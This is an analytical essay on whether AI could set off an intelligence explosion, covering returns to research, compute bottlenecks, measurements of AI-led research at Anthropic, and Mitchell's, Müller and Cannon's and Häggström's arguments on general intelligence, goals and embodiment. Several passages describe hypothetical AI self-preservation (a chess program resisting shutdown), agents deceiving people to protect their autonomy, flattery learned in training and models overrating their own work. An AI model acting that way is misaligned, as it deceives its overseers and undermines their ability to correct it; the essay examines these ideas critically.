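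The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is less secure than these figures suggest, because it depends heavily on the return to research. The paper lists another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. By the same calculation, self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. A third study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds that efficiency in the first stage of training grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 a year, which would push the threshold well above 15%.

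Earlier estimates did not settle the question either. According to Cunningham and his colleagues, a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and others and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation, both found that past advances in software do not make further advances easy enough for growth to accelerate by itself. It could accelerate only with the extra feedback from AI systems that do research. Writers sometimes use r for the return to research, which is λ divided by β in the innovation model. This r differs from the exponent in the growth equation, but both pass 1 at the same point if AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to efficiency.

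### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The estimates above assume that AI researchers could keep working productively with a fixed number of chips, but AI research consists largely of experiments, which also need chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that never became part of a product.

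A large increase in AI labour could greatly speed up progress if clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. But if every new idea needs a large test run, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to test which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

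An AI company could run a better test by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but admit that it would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or twice both.

Computing power might also limit what good algorithms can do. Gundlach and his colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have helped most in large training runs. In the most extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, algorithm quality and computing power. With computing power fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and further improvements add nothing. With computing power at 20, better algorithms could raise capability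 to 400. In this extreme case, a company that automated all its research but could not get more chips would soon stop gaining from better algorithms.

Another explanation of the same finding is more favorable to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Companies have been adding chips every year, so their researchers have looked for algorithms that work well with many chips. If chips became scarce, the researchers might find algorithms that made better use of the chips they had. The historical record can't show whether this would work, because the number of chips has kept growing.

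Even with enough chips, a large number of AI researchers could not do everything at once, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can choose the next one. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that such constraints could delay a singularity even after research is automated. In the innovation model, these constraints lower λ, so twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. This matters especially for AI, because it is much easier to add researchers by copying a program than to speed up an experiment.

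### How much AI research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a direct measure of how far it has automated its own research, which it presents as a way to let the public see what goes on inside AI companies. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

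Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close human direction. None of the work reached level 5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the figures come from Anthropic's Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. A model might overrate its own contribution, but this would explain the whole increase only if the overrating had grown much larger between February and August.

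AI could do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress. It could lead a quarter of all tasks and save little time if those tasks were easy, or if checking them took as long as doing them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks of AI ability may not show how much research companies have automated, and proposes other measures, such as how much of the research budget goes to capital.

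It also matters which parts of research AI can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent is a model that can use a computer and carry out a long task by itself. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper, which the original papers' authors graded as they would a conference submission.

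The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They used less than half their budget for model use. Other AI systems pointed out many of the problems in their reviews that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

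Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI mostly failed at judging which ideas to pursue and when to start again, and grader bias is unlikely to explain that. These failures suggest that human researchers were still a bottleneck in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

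### Whether progress has accelerated

AI can make research considerably faster even when human judgement is a bottleneck. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but did not believe that AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

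The first detailed outside estimate came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

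METR found that the rate of progress had doubled, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's finding therefore does not contradict Anthropic's earlier view that AI had not doubled the rate of progress.

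Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered without much thought and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Amdahl's law would predict roughly the gap between 12 and 1.7 if AI helped enormously with some parts of research and hardly at all with others.

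METR's estimate could also be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI research agents do best, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Other researchers cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

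One would expect a doubled rate of progress early in an intelligence explosion, but a process that is about to stall could produce it too. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of chips and people. Anthropic held neither fixed, and a company racing others is unlikely to do so. Its training compute may have grown no faster than before, but that does not mean it stopped growing. If growth in computing power slowed, the gains from AI might continue, or they might turn out to have depended on the new chips.

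METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

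## The claim that human limitations belong to general intelligence

Estimates of how fast AI could improve itself assume that a machine can do more and more of a researcher's work while remaining as fast, precise and easy to copy as other software. Mitchell doubts that a machine with general intelligence would keep these advantages. She made this argument most boldly in her 2019 newspaper essay, and more cautiously in 2021 when discussing a fallacy she calls "Intelligence is all in the brain".

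### Mitchell's reasoning

Her argument has five steps:

1. People who forecast superintelligence imagine a machine with the generality of a human mind and the speed, precision and programmability of a computer.
2. Human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and nobody can easily separate its attributes, such as emotions, desires and a sense of selfhood.
3. It evolved largely so that people could live in groups. Emotions and "irrational" biases may be what makes people general thinkers and not "narrow savants".
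4. So general intelligence probably cannot exist without these apparent shortcomings, in people or in machines.
5. So superintelligence without humanlike limitations may be a myth.

The forecasters she has in mind expect the machine to read every existing book quickly, then use logic to make discoveries that increase its own power. They expect it to have a "pure" intelligence, without slowness, emotions, biases or the need for sleep.

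Her evidence that intelligence is integrated comes from research on people. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, human learning depends on curiosity, watching where other people look, and aims such as cooperation and imitation. A toddler who follows an adult's gaze can tell which object a new word refers to. A learner with better logic but none of these traits might learn much less from the same conversation.

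The argument is weakest in the step from people to machines, and Mitchell admits that she "can't prove it". She also limits the claim to machines that "operate in our human world", so it might not apply to a machine that only designed computer chips. In the 2021 paper she says only that it is "not at all clear" that the attributes of human intelligence can be separated. That doubt is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence can't be built.

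The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making related criticisms of AI for decades. Mitchell borrows his account of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in AI programs is progress along a continuum that ends in real AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle researchers kept failing to anticipate.

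If Dreyfus was right, Good's argument fails at an earlier step than the one Mitchell objects to, because people would never build the first ultraintelligent machine. But the comparison with the monkey assumes that the methods of AI have a limit, as a tree has a top. Only attempts to build more general systems can show whether that limit exists.

### Three readings of the objection

The claim that human limitations belong to general intelligence can be read in three ways, and only some of them would trouble Good:

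| Reading | Claim | Effect on Good's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human limitations are integral to human intelligence | None, since the claim is only about people |
| Functional | Any general intelligence needs functional analogues of them, which do the same jobs | The machine is harder to build, but still possible unless the analogues are very costly |
| Strict | Any general intelligence must share the limitations themselves | An ultraintelligent machine is impossible if the limitations keep it near human ability |

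Childhood, for example, looks like a severe limitation, since people need years of care before they can look after themselves. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* reports that at a workshop Mitchell helped to organise, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that evolution gave humans a long childhood so that they could explore. Any learner has to choose between using the best strategy it knows and trying others. Trying others means giving up some reward now, but a learner that never does so may miss something much better. A common solution in machine learning is to explore a great deal at first and gradually less, and Gopnik argues that a long childhood lets humans do the same.

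On the human reading, people would be less intelligent without a childhood. On the functional reading, any general intelligence needs an early period of exploration, which a program might complete in days. On the strict reading, any general intelligence would need years of helplessness, which is hard to believe.

The strict reading is more plausible for some biases. A mental shortcut saves time by ignoring information, so it will give the wrong answer whenever the ignored information matters. A machine that takes the same shortcut will make the same mistakes, however good its hardware is. With more computing power it could take fewer shortcuts, but no machine has enough to consider everything.

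The functional reading can also weaken Good's argument, depending on how much time the analogues take. A machine that had to rest for one hour a day would lose about 4% of its working time, which would hardly matter. But suppose each new design had to spend twenty years living among people before it acquired common sense. Engineers could copy a machine that had done this, but a better design would have to start again. Ten generations would take 200 years, which is too slow for an explosion in Good's sense.

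Mitchell's words fit different readings in different places. The 2021 paper mostly supports the human reading, while the workshop report's suggestion that human limits might be "convergent design features" is close to the functional one. In the essay, Mitchell writes that general intelligence can't be isolated from "all these apparent shortcomings". This could mean that a machine must have all of them, or only that it must have at least some. A machine with a few biases but no tiredness or slowness would satisfy the weaker reading and could still be ultraintelligent. To reach her conclusion about superintelligence, Mitchell needs either the stricter reading or evidence that the functional analogues would seriously limit a machine.

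### Whose machine the objection rules out

Mitchell's essay is partly adapted from her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In a review titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Warne (2020) describes the book as Mitchell's attempt to work out whether the singularity is near. Good's prediction is therefore part of what she questions, although she does not name him in the essay.

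Her description of a "pure" intelligence doesn't fit Good very well. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets a standard of performance and doesn't specify whether the machine has emotions or biases. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he also wrote that designing the machine requires a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, or both, so he evidently considered human psychology relevant.

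The objection does apply to Good's assumption that builders can combine the strengths of people and computers. In a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people are more imaginative. An ultraintelligent machine would need both sets of strengths. If imagination depends on the same features that make people slow and inaccurate, then adding it to a machine would take away some of the machine's advantage in speed and accuracy.

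Bostrom also defines superintelligence by performance. He calls his definition "noncommittal" about how a superintelligence is implemented (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). A superintelligence with strong emotions would meet the definition as long as it greatly outperformed people. Mitchell's objection therefore counts more against one way of picturing superintelligence than against the concept.

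### From human minds to all minds

Two features can be inseparable in one kind of system and separable in another. A human heart can't pump blood without producing a pulse, because it pumps by squeezing. Some implanted heart pumps use a spinning rotor instead, and patients with these pumps may have no pulse a doctor can feel. But these patients are more prone to bleeding in the gut, and doctors suspect the weak pulse is one cause. So circulation doesn't require a pulse, though the pulse may do something else useful that engineers have to take into account.

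Human emotions and biases might be inseparable from human intelligence for three reasons. Evolution modifies what already exists, so it may have built reasoning on top of older emotional systems because they were available. An engineer starting afresh wouldn't have to do the same. Emotions and biases might also be shortcuts that a brain needs because its time and energy are limited. Any machine would need shortcuts too, though it might have far more of both resources. Finally, the task itself might require something like an emotion or a bias, in which case no design could do the task without it.

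Mitchell's evidence that human intelligence is integrated fits all these explanations, but only the last would support a claim about every possible mind. Scarcity would support the weaker claim that all minds need shortcuts, but not that they need the same ones humans do.

Mitchell writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking. Even if this is true, one would expect it whether or not a machine could separate them, because psychologists and neuroscientists study people and animals, whose minds all evolved. They have never been able to study a mind designed without emotions.

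Her evolutionary argument has a similar limitation. If biases and emotions evolved to help people live in groups, a machine that doesn't live in a group may not need them. It would still have to understand groups to deal with people, and having human feelings may be the easiest way to understand them, but it may not be the only one. A doctor can learn to predict how a patient with a phobia will behave without having the phobia, although it is harder to imagine someone doing this for every human feeling at once.

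None of this shows that a general intelligence without human limitations is possible. People who expect one have no example to point to either, since human minds are the only ones that everybody agrees are generally intelligent. How much they need to prove depends on what they claim. Good said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. Anyone that confident about building such a machine needs an answer to Mitchell, but someone who says only that it might be possible, and that people should prepare for it, does not need to prove her wrong.

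### Whether a thinking computer could add fast

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". Mitchell uses his answer to argue that a thinking machine would lose a computer's speed.

Human neurons carry out a huge amount of computation, but nobody can load numbers into their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter calls the level of conscious thought the "symbol level". He thought it lucky that this level has no access to the neurons, because access would make us "addle-brained". Mitchell infers that a thinking computer would contain fast arithmetic circuits but would have no more access to them than we have to our neurons.

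Language models confirm part of this. The chips that run a model perform trillions of multiplications a second, yet the model may get 48,217 × 9,364 wrong if it has to answer immediately. The chips use those multiplications to compute the probability of each possible next word, and the model can't use them directly to do the arithmetic in a user's question.

But a model that can run code can easily avoid this problem. It writes and runs a line of code that multiplies the two numbers, then reads the result, 451,503,988. Developers now routinely give models such tools. The model still has no access to its own circuits, and it isn't overwhelmed with detail by the tool, which returns only the final number. The machine can therefore add fast even if the barrier that Hofstadter described remains.

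A model gains more from a calculator than a person does. A person needs several seconds to key in two numbers and soon gets bored, while a model can write a program that does a million such calculations and use the results in its next step. It can also use code to search a database or simulate an electrical circuit. Good had something close to this in mind when he proposed joining a neural network to an ordinary computer.

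Tools help only after someone has stated the problem exactly. A program can add up a list of costs, but it can't decide which costs to include when judging whether a new bridge is worth building. If that kind of judgement is slow, faster arithmetic won't speed up the whole task much. Similarly, human review can hold up a company whose AI writes most of its code.

Faster chips could speed up the judgement as well. A model that runs on hardware twice as fast produces the same words in half the time, without any access to its own circuits. A machine also doesn't need such access to be programmable, which is the third computer-like advantage on Mitchell's list. Its connection strengths are numbers in a file, which it could copy or change as a human engineer would. Knowing which changes would be improvements is much harder, but a person can't even make a copy of their brain to experiment on.

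Hofstadter similarly speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse to play because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that events had thoroughly disproved this. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, but it couldn't learn, had no idea of strategy and couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" Davis was writing after Deep Blue lost a 1996 match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom it beat the following year.

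Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point. Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, work out the program's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis expected this power of abstraction to remain enormously valuable even if a later program beat every human at chess.

In his guesses about adding and chess, Hofstadter assumed that a thinking machine's abilities would come in the same combinations as a person's. Both guesses were wrong as stated. Deep Blue still fits Mitchell's view, because she expects a machine without human qualities to be exceptional only within a narrow area. A language model that runs code is harder to reconcile with her view, because it is much less narrow and can still use a computer's arithmetic.

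Language models have surprised Hofstadter too. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him saying he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals go in only one direction. By his own account, his intuitions about what thinking requires have been unreliable, so his "perhaps not" is weak evidence about what all thinking machines must be like.

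### Common sense and the machine's goals

Mitchell also thinks that a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it lived in human society and culture, and that nobody could simply insert them. In her view, common sense, values and social judgement would temper how the machine pursued its objectives, because general intelligence requires these qualities. If she is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but Good would have less reason to worry about whether the machine was docile.

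She objects to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It devises ingenious ways to make them and uses up the Earth's resources in the process.

Mitchell and Russell argued about this in February 2021 on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. The motion was that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Mitchell, who opposed it, said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions. Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and that it would be a mistake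 to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful AI system could have goals good or bad for people, and that it seems very hard to specify in advance everything we count as good.

Mitchell's argument works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but not against one that understands them perfectly and has a different goal. A swindler has to understand a victim's hopes very well to exploit them for money. Similarly, a climate machine might know that its designers wanted people to stay alive, but use this knowledge only to predict how they would resist.

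In an online comment on Mitchell's 2021 paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that early descriptions of AI as "purely rational" were misguided. He also found it plausible that advanced AI would have emotions, cultural biases, a strong sense of self and common sense. But he wrote that sociopaths have all of these, and that we wouldn't want them to have superhuman intelligence.

Ngo's example of sociopaths shows that the human qualities Mitchell lists don't guarantee decent values. It gives less support to the orthogonality thesis, because sociopaths want familiar things such as money, power and excitement, and as far as anyone knows, none has wanted only to make paperclips. Mitchell could therefore accept the example and still hold that general intelligence restricts the range of possible goals. But this restriction would offer little reassurance if the remaining range included a sociopath's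 goals.

It also matters whether the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible or what is likely. Bostrom points out that an intelligent social species might care about cooperation, loyalty and reputation, while an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts this as a reply to anyone who thinks AI is bound to behave morally, but objects that people wrongly infer a much stronger claim from this possibility and so overestimate the chance of a hostile AI. Mitchell's account of how a machine's objectives would develop can be read as a prediction about what is likely, which the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser would not refute.

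The way developers train language models partly supports her view. A model learns a lot of common sense from human writing, and later training shapes its tendencies. Developers don't write a final goal into its code. But the scores used in that later training can reward the wrong thing. If human raters prefer answers that flatter them, training will make flattery more likely, even if the model can generate a good explanation of why flattery is bad advice.

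Other sceptics about the dangers of AI disagree with Mitchell about goals. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect intelligent machines to want to take over the world. His view that intelligence comes with no particular goals is incompatible with Mitchell's view that general intelligence comes with sensible ones, though both use their views to argue that AI is not a threat. Torres replies to arguments like Pinker's by saying that a machine could be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone, just as people who build suburbs destroy ant colonies without hating ants.

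At Mitchell's own workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about machines that can monitor their own work and change direction. As *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* reports, he argued that such agents would have reasons, whatever their goals, to deceive people and protect their autonomy. He recommended that AI systems only propose solutions and that people choose among them.

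### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon give a different argument for the view that goals and intelligence go together. It relies on the ability to reflect, and emotions and biases play no part in it. They start from what they take to be the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
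2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They quote Good's 1965 passage as a summary of the thinking behind the first premise, and they accept that each premise is true in the right sense of "intelligence". But they think the two senses are different. The first premise is about general intelligence, a mind like ours with greater abilities. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, which is how they understand Legg and Hutter's definition. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

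They illustrate the difference with a chess program. An ordinary one is superhuman at chess but harmless, because it considers only moves on the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a more dangerous one, which works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. To do this, it has to consider the world beyond the chessboard. Müller and Cannon argue that if a machine can work out that it can't win when it is turned off, it should also be able to consider whether some things are more important than winning, as people can when they let a child win.

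In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the one it has.

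There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a paperclip maximiser meets a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser will adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser really does change its final goal, but it does so because its old goal favours the option that produces the most paperclips.

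He also denies that a machine must be missing something if it never concludes that killing people is bad. Greater intelligence makes some statements harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. If a machine cares only about winning at Go, and "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is also false from its point of view. The machine can understand what humans mean by the sentence and still have no reason to act on it.

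This reply would fail if there were moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but does not rule it out, and he admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Objective morality would not necessarily protect us either. If the best possible outcome were the greatest total amount of pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that feels more pleasure for the same mass.

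A possibility between these extremes, which Häggström credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that a reflective machine would settle on one of a limited number of goals. Designers would then have some choice about the machine's eventual goals, but less than the orthogonality thesis allows. Mitchell's prediction fits this possibility fairly well if growing up among people would steer a machine towards the more humane of these goals.

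Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their objection does little to undermine Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. They do not dispute that machines could become superintelligent, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage. A series of machines could also improve one another with instrumental intelligence alone, as long as it was broad enough for AI research. But if such research requires the ability to reconsider what one is doing, the machines might also begin to question the aim of building better machines.

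Häggström's argument assumes a machine with one clear final goal. People often change their minds about what to live for, but Häggström suggests that this reflects human confusion more than greater intelligence, since we don't know exactly what our final goals are, or whether we have any. He treats untidy goals as a human limitation that a superintelligent machine would lack, which is the kind of assumption Mitchell questions. If a general intelligence necessarily had conflicting desires that changed with experience, it would have no single standard for rejecting every alternative, and its goals would be easier to influence, for better or worse.

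## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Good wanted to give his machine eyes and limbs, but only because they would make it easier to teach. Mitchell's objection draws on embodied cognition, a family of theories based on the stronger idea that thinking depends on having a body that perceives and acts. She contrasts this with a view that arose in psychology in the mid-twentieth century, that the mind is a kind of computer and the body only handles its input and output. She thinks nearly all AI research has taken that view for granted, and compares today's neural networks to a brain in a vat.

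People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean that concepts get their meaning from perception and action, that the body does part of the thinking, or that bodily needs give an agent its goals. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would require something different of a machine.

### What a body might contribute

The best-known argument that even abstract concepts come from bodily experience is in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. English speakers say prices rise and sales have sunk. Lakoff and Johnson argue that people talk this way because everyone has watched a pile grow taller as somebody adds to it. They learn to link quantity with height, and then use what they know about height to think about prices. If that is right, someone who had never seen or handled anything would lack the foundation for ideas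 that seem to have nothing to do with the body, such as inflation. But everyday language can't settle the matter, because people may keep using a metaphor after they stop thinking in the way that produced it. They still say the sun rises, for example, although they know the earth turns.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built the standard examples of robots whose bodies reduce the need for computation. Most mobile robots of the 1980s mapped their surroundings and planned a route before they moved, but Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis could clamber over rough ground without doing either. Whenever a leg was in the air, one simple program swung it forward and another made the other legs push back a little, which moved the robot along.

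Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier took this idea further in 1999. According to *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the way an animal or robot moves comes partly from its shape, weight distribution and friction with the ground, not only from a central controller. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described an extreme case, a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motor or computer because gravity swings its legs like pendulums.

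A good body therefore reduces the computing needed to control movement. But a robot with a clumsier body can also walk if a fast enough computer keeps correcting its balance, so more computing can sometimes replace a better body. Walking is also very different from designing a computer chip. The nearest equivalent in abstract thought may be counting on one's fingers or doing a sum on paper, where something outside the brain holds the intermediate results. A language model does something similar when it writes out its working before answering.

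A living body also has to keep certain quantities within narrow limits, which gives it goals. Human body temperature stays near 37°C. A simple model treats the distance from that point as a drive, D = |T − 37|, and any reduction in the drive as a reward. If moving into the shade lowers someone's temperature from 38°C to 37.5°C, the drive falls from 1 to 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.5. If the person starts at 36.5°C, the same half-degree drop raises the drive from 0.5 to 1, which gives a penalty. Hunger works in much the same way, so the first slice of bread is more rewarding than the tenth.

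A machine without a body has no needs like hunger, but it can still pursue goals. Reinforcement learning requires only a score, which need not involve a body. A robot that had to keep its own battery charged would learn to balance this against its other work, as animals balance feeding against safety. That might make it more independent, but a machine on mains electricity can work on a chip design without managing its own energy supply.

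### Action words and the motor system

If people understand words by partly re-enacting what they describe, reading about a movement should activate the brain areas that control it. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of evidence that it does. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2004, Olaf Hauk and two colleagues had people silently read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each kind of verb activated parts of the motor system next to, or overlapping with, the parts active when people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

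A scan can't show whether this activity helps people understand the word or only follows from understanding it. The word "lemon" may make your mouth water, for example, but salivating doesn't help you understand the word.

Other experiments look for an effect on what people do. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, which had 35 participants, the difference was 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect,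 and it became one of the standard pieces of evidence for embodied cognition.

Morey and colleagues, who included Glenberg and Kaschak themselves, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. They published their plan in advance and decided that they would treat an effect below 2.5% as negligible. After exclusions they had 1,278 participants, of whom 903 were native English speakers. The native speakers took this long, on average, to begin their answer:

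| | Answer towards the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence about movement away from the body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The two matching combinations add up to 3,870 milliseconds, and so do the two mismatching ones, so the effect in these averages is zero. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the true effect could be about half a percent in either direction. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. The results from non-native speakers were similar but less trustworthy, because these participants made so many errors that their laboratories typically had to discard 16 of the 40 test sentences.

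Morey and colleagues don't think this refutes embodied cognition. They tested one version of one experiment, and their result has no clear bearing on the brain scans. But the scans have lost some of their support, because the best-known effect of motor activity on how people respond to a sentence probably never existed.

### People who lack a limb or a sense

People who have never been able to perform an action provide a more direct test, because they can't understand it by re-enacting it. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2015) tested five people born without upper limbs. They showed videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar and cutting with scissors, and revealed each video gradually to find out how much people needed to see to recognize the action. All five did as well as the control group.

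The two psychologists then reduced the actions to a few moving dots marking the actor's joints. Compared with the controls, three of the five recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, while the other two did slightly better with arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision was enough to recognise actions without the motor system, even in extreme conditions.

They changed their minds after testing three more people. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared all eight with 27 controls in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. The eight recognised ordinary mimed actions as well as the controls did, but as a group they were significantly worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions from moving dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza liken the motor system's contribution to lip-reading, which helps in a noisy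 room but isn't needed in a quiet one. When a movement is hard to make out, silently imitating it may keep it in memory long enough for the viewer to work out what it was.

The group had only eight people, and some had partial limbs. One had normal working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders. But three had no arms or hands, so their experience of hand actions came entirely from watching other people. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes a similar result for people born with facial paralysis, but it also raises the possibility that some of them compensated by developing unusually efficient vision.

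The body matters more in tasks about the body itself. In one test, people look at a picture of a rotated hand and decide whether it is a left or a right hand. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that they take longer when the pictured position would be awkward for their own hand, which suggests that they imagine moving it there. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* that people born without one hand made more errors than either two-handed people or amputees. But such tasks are a tiny part of what people mean by general intelligence.

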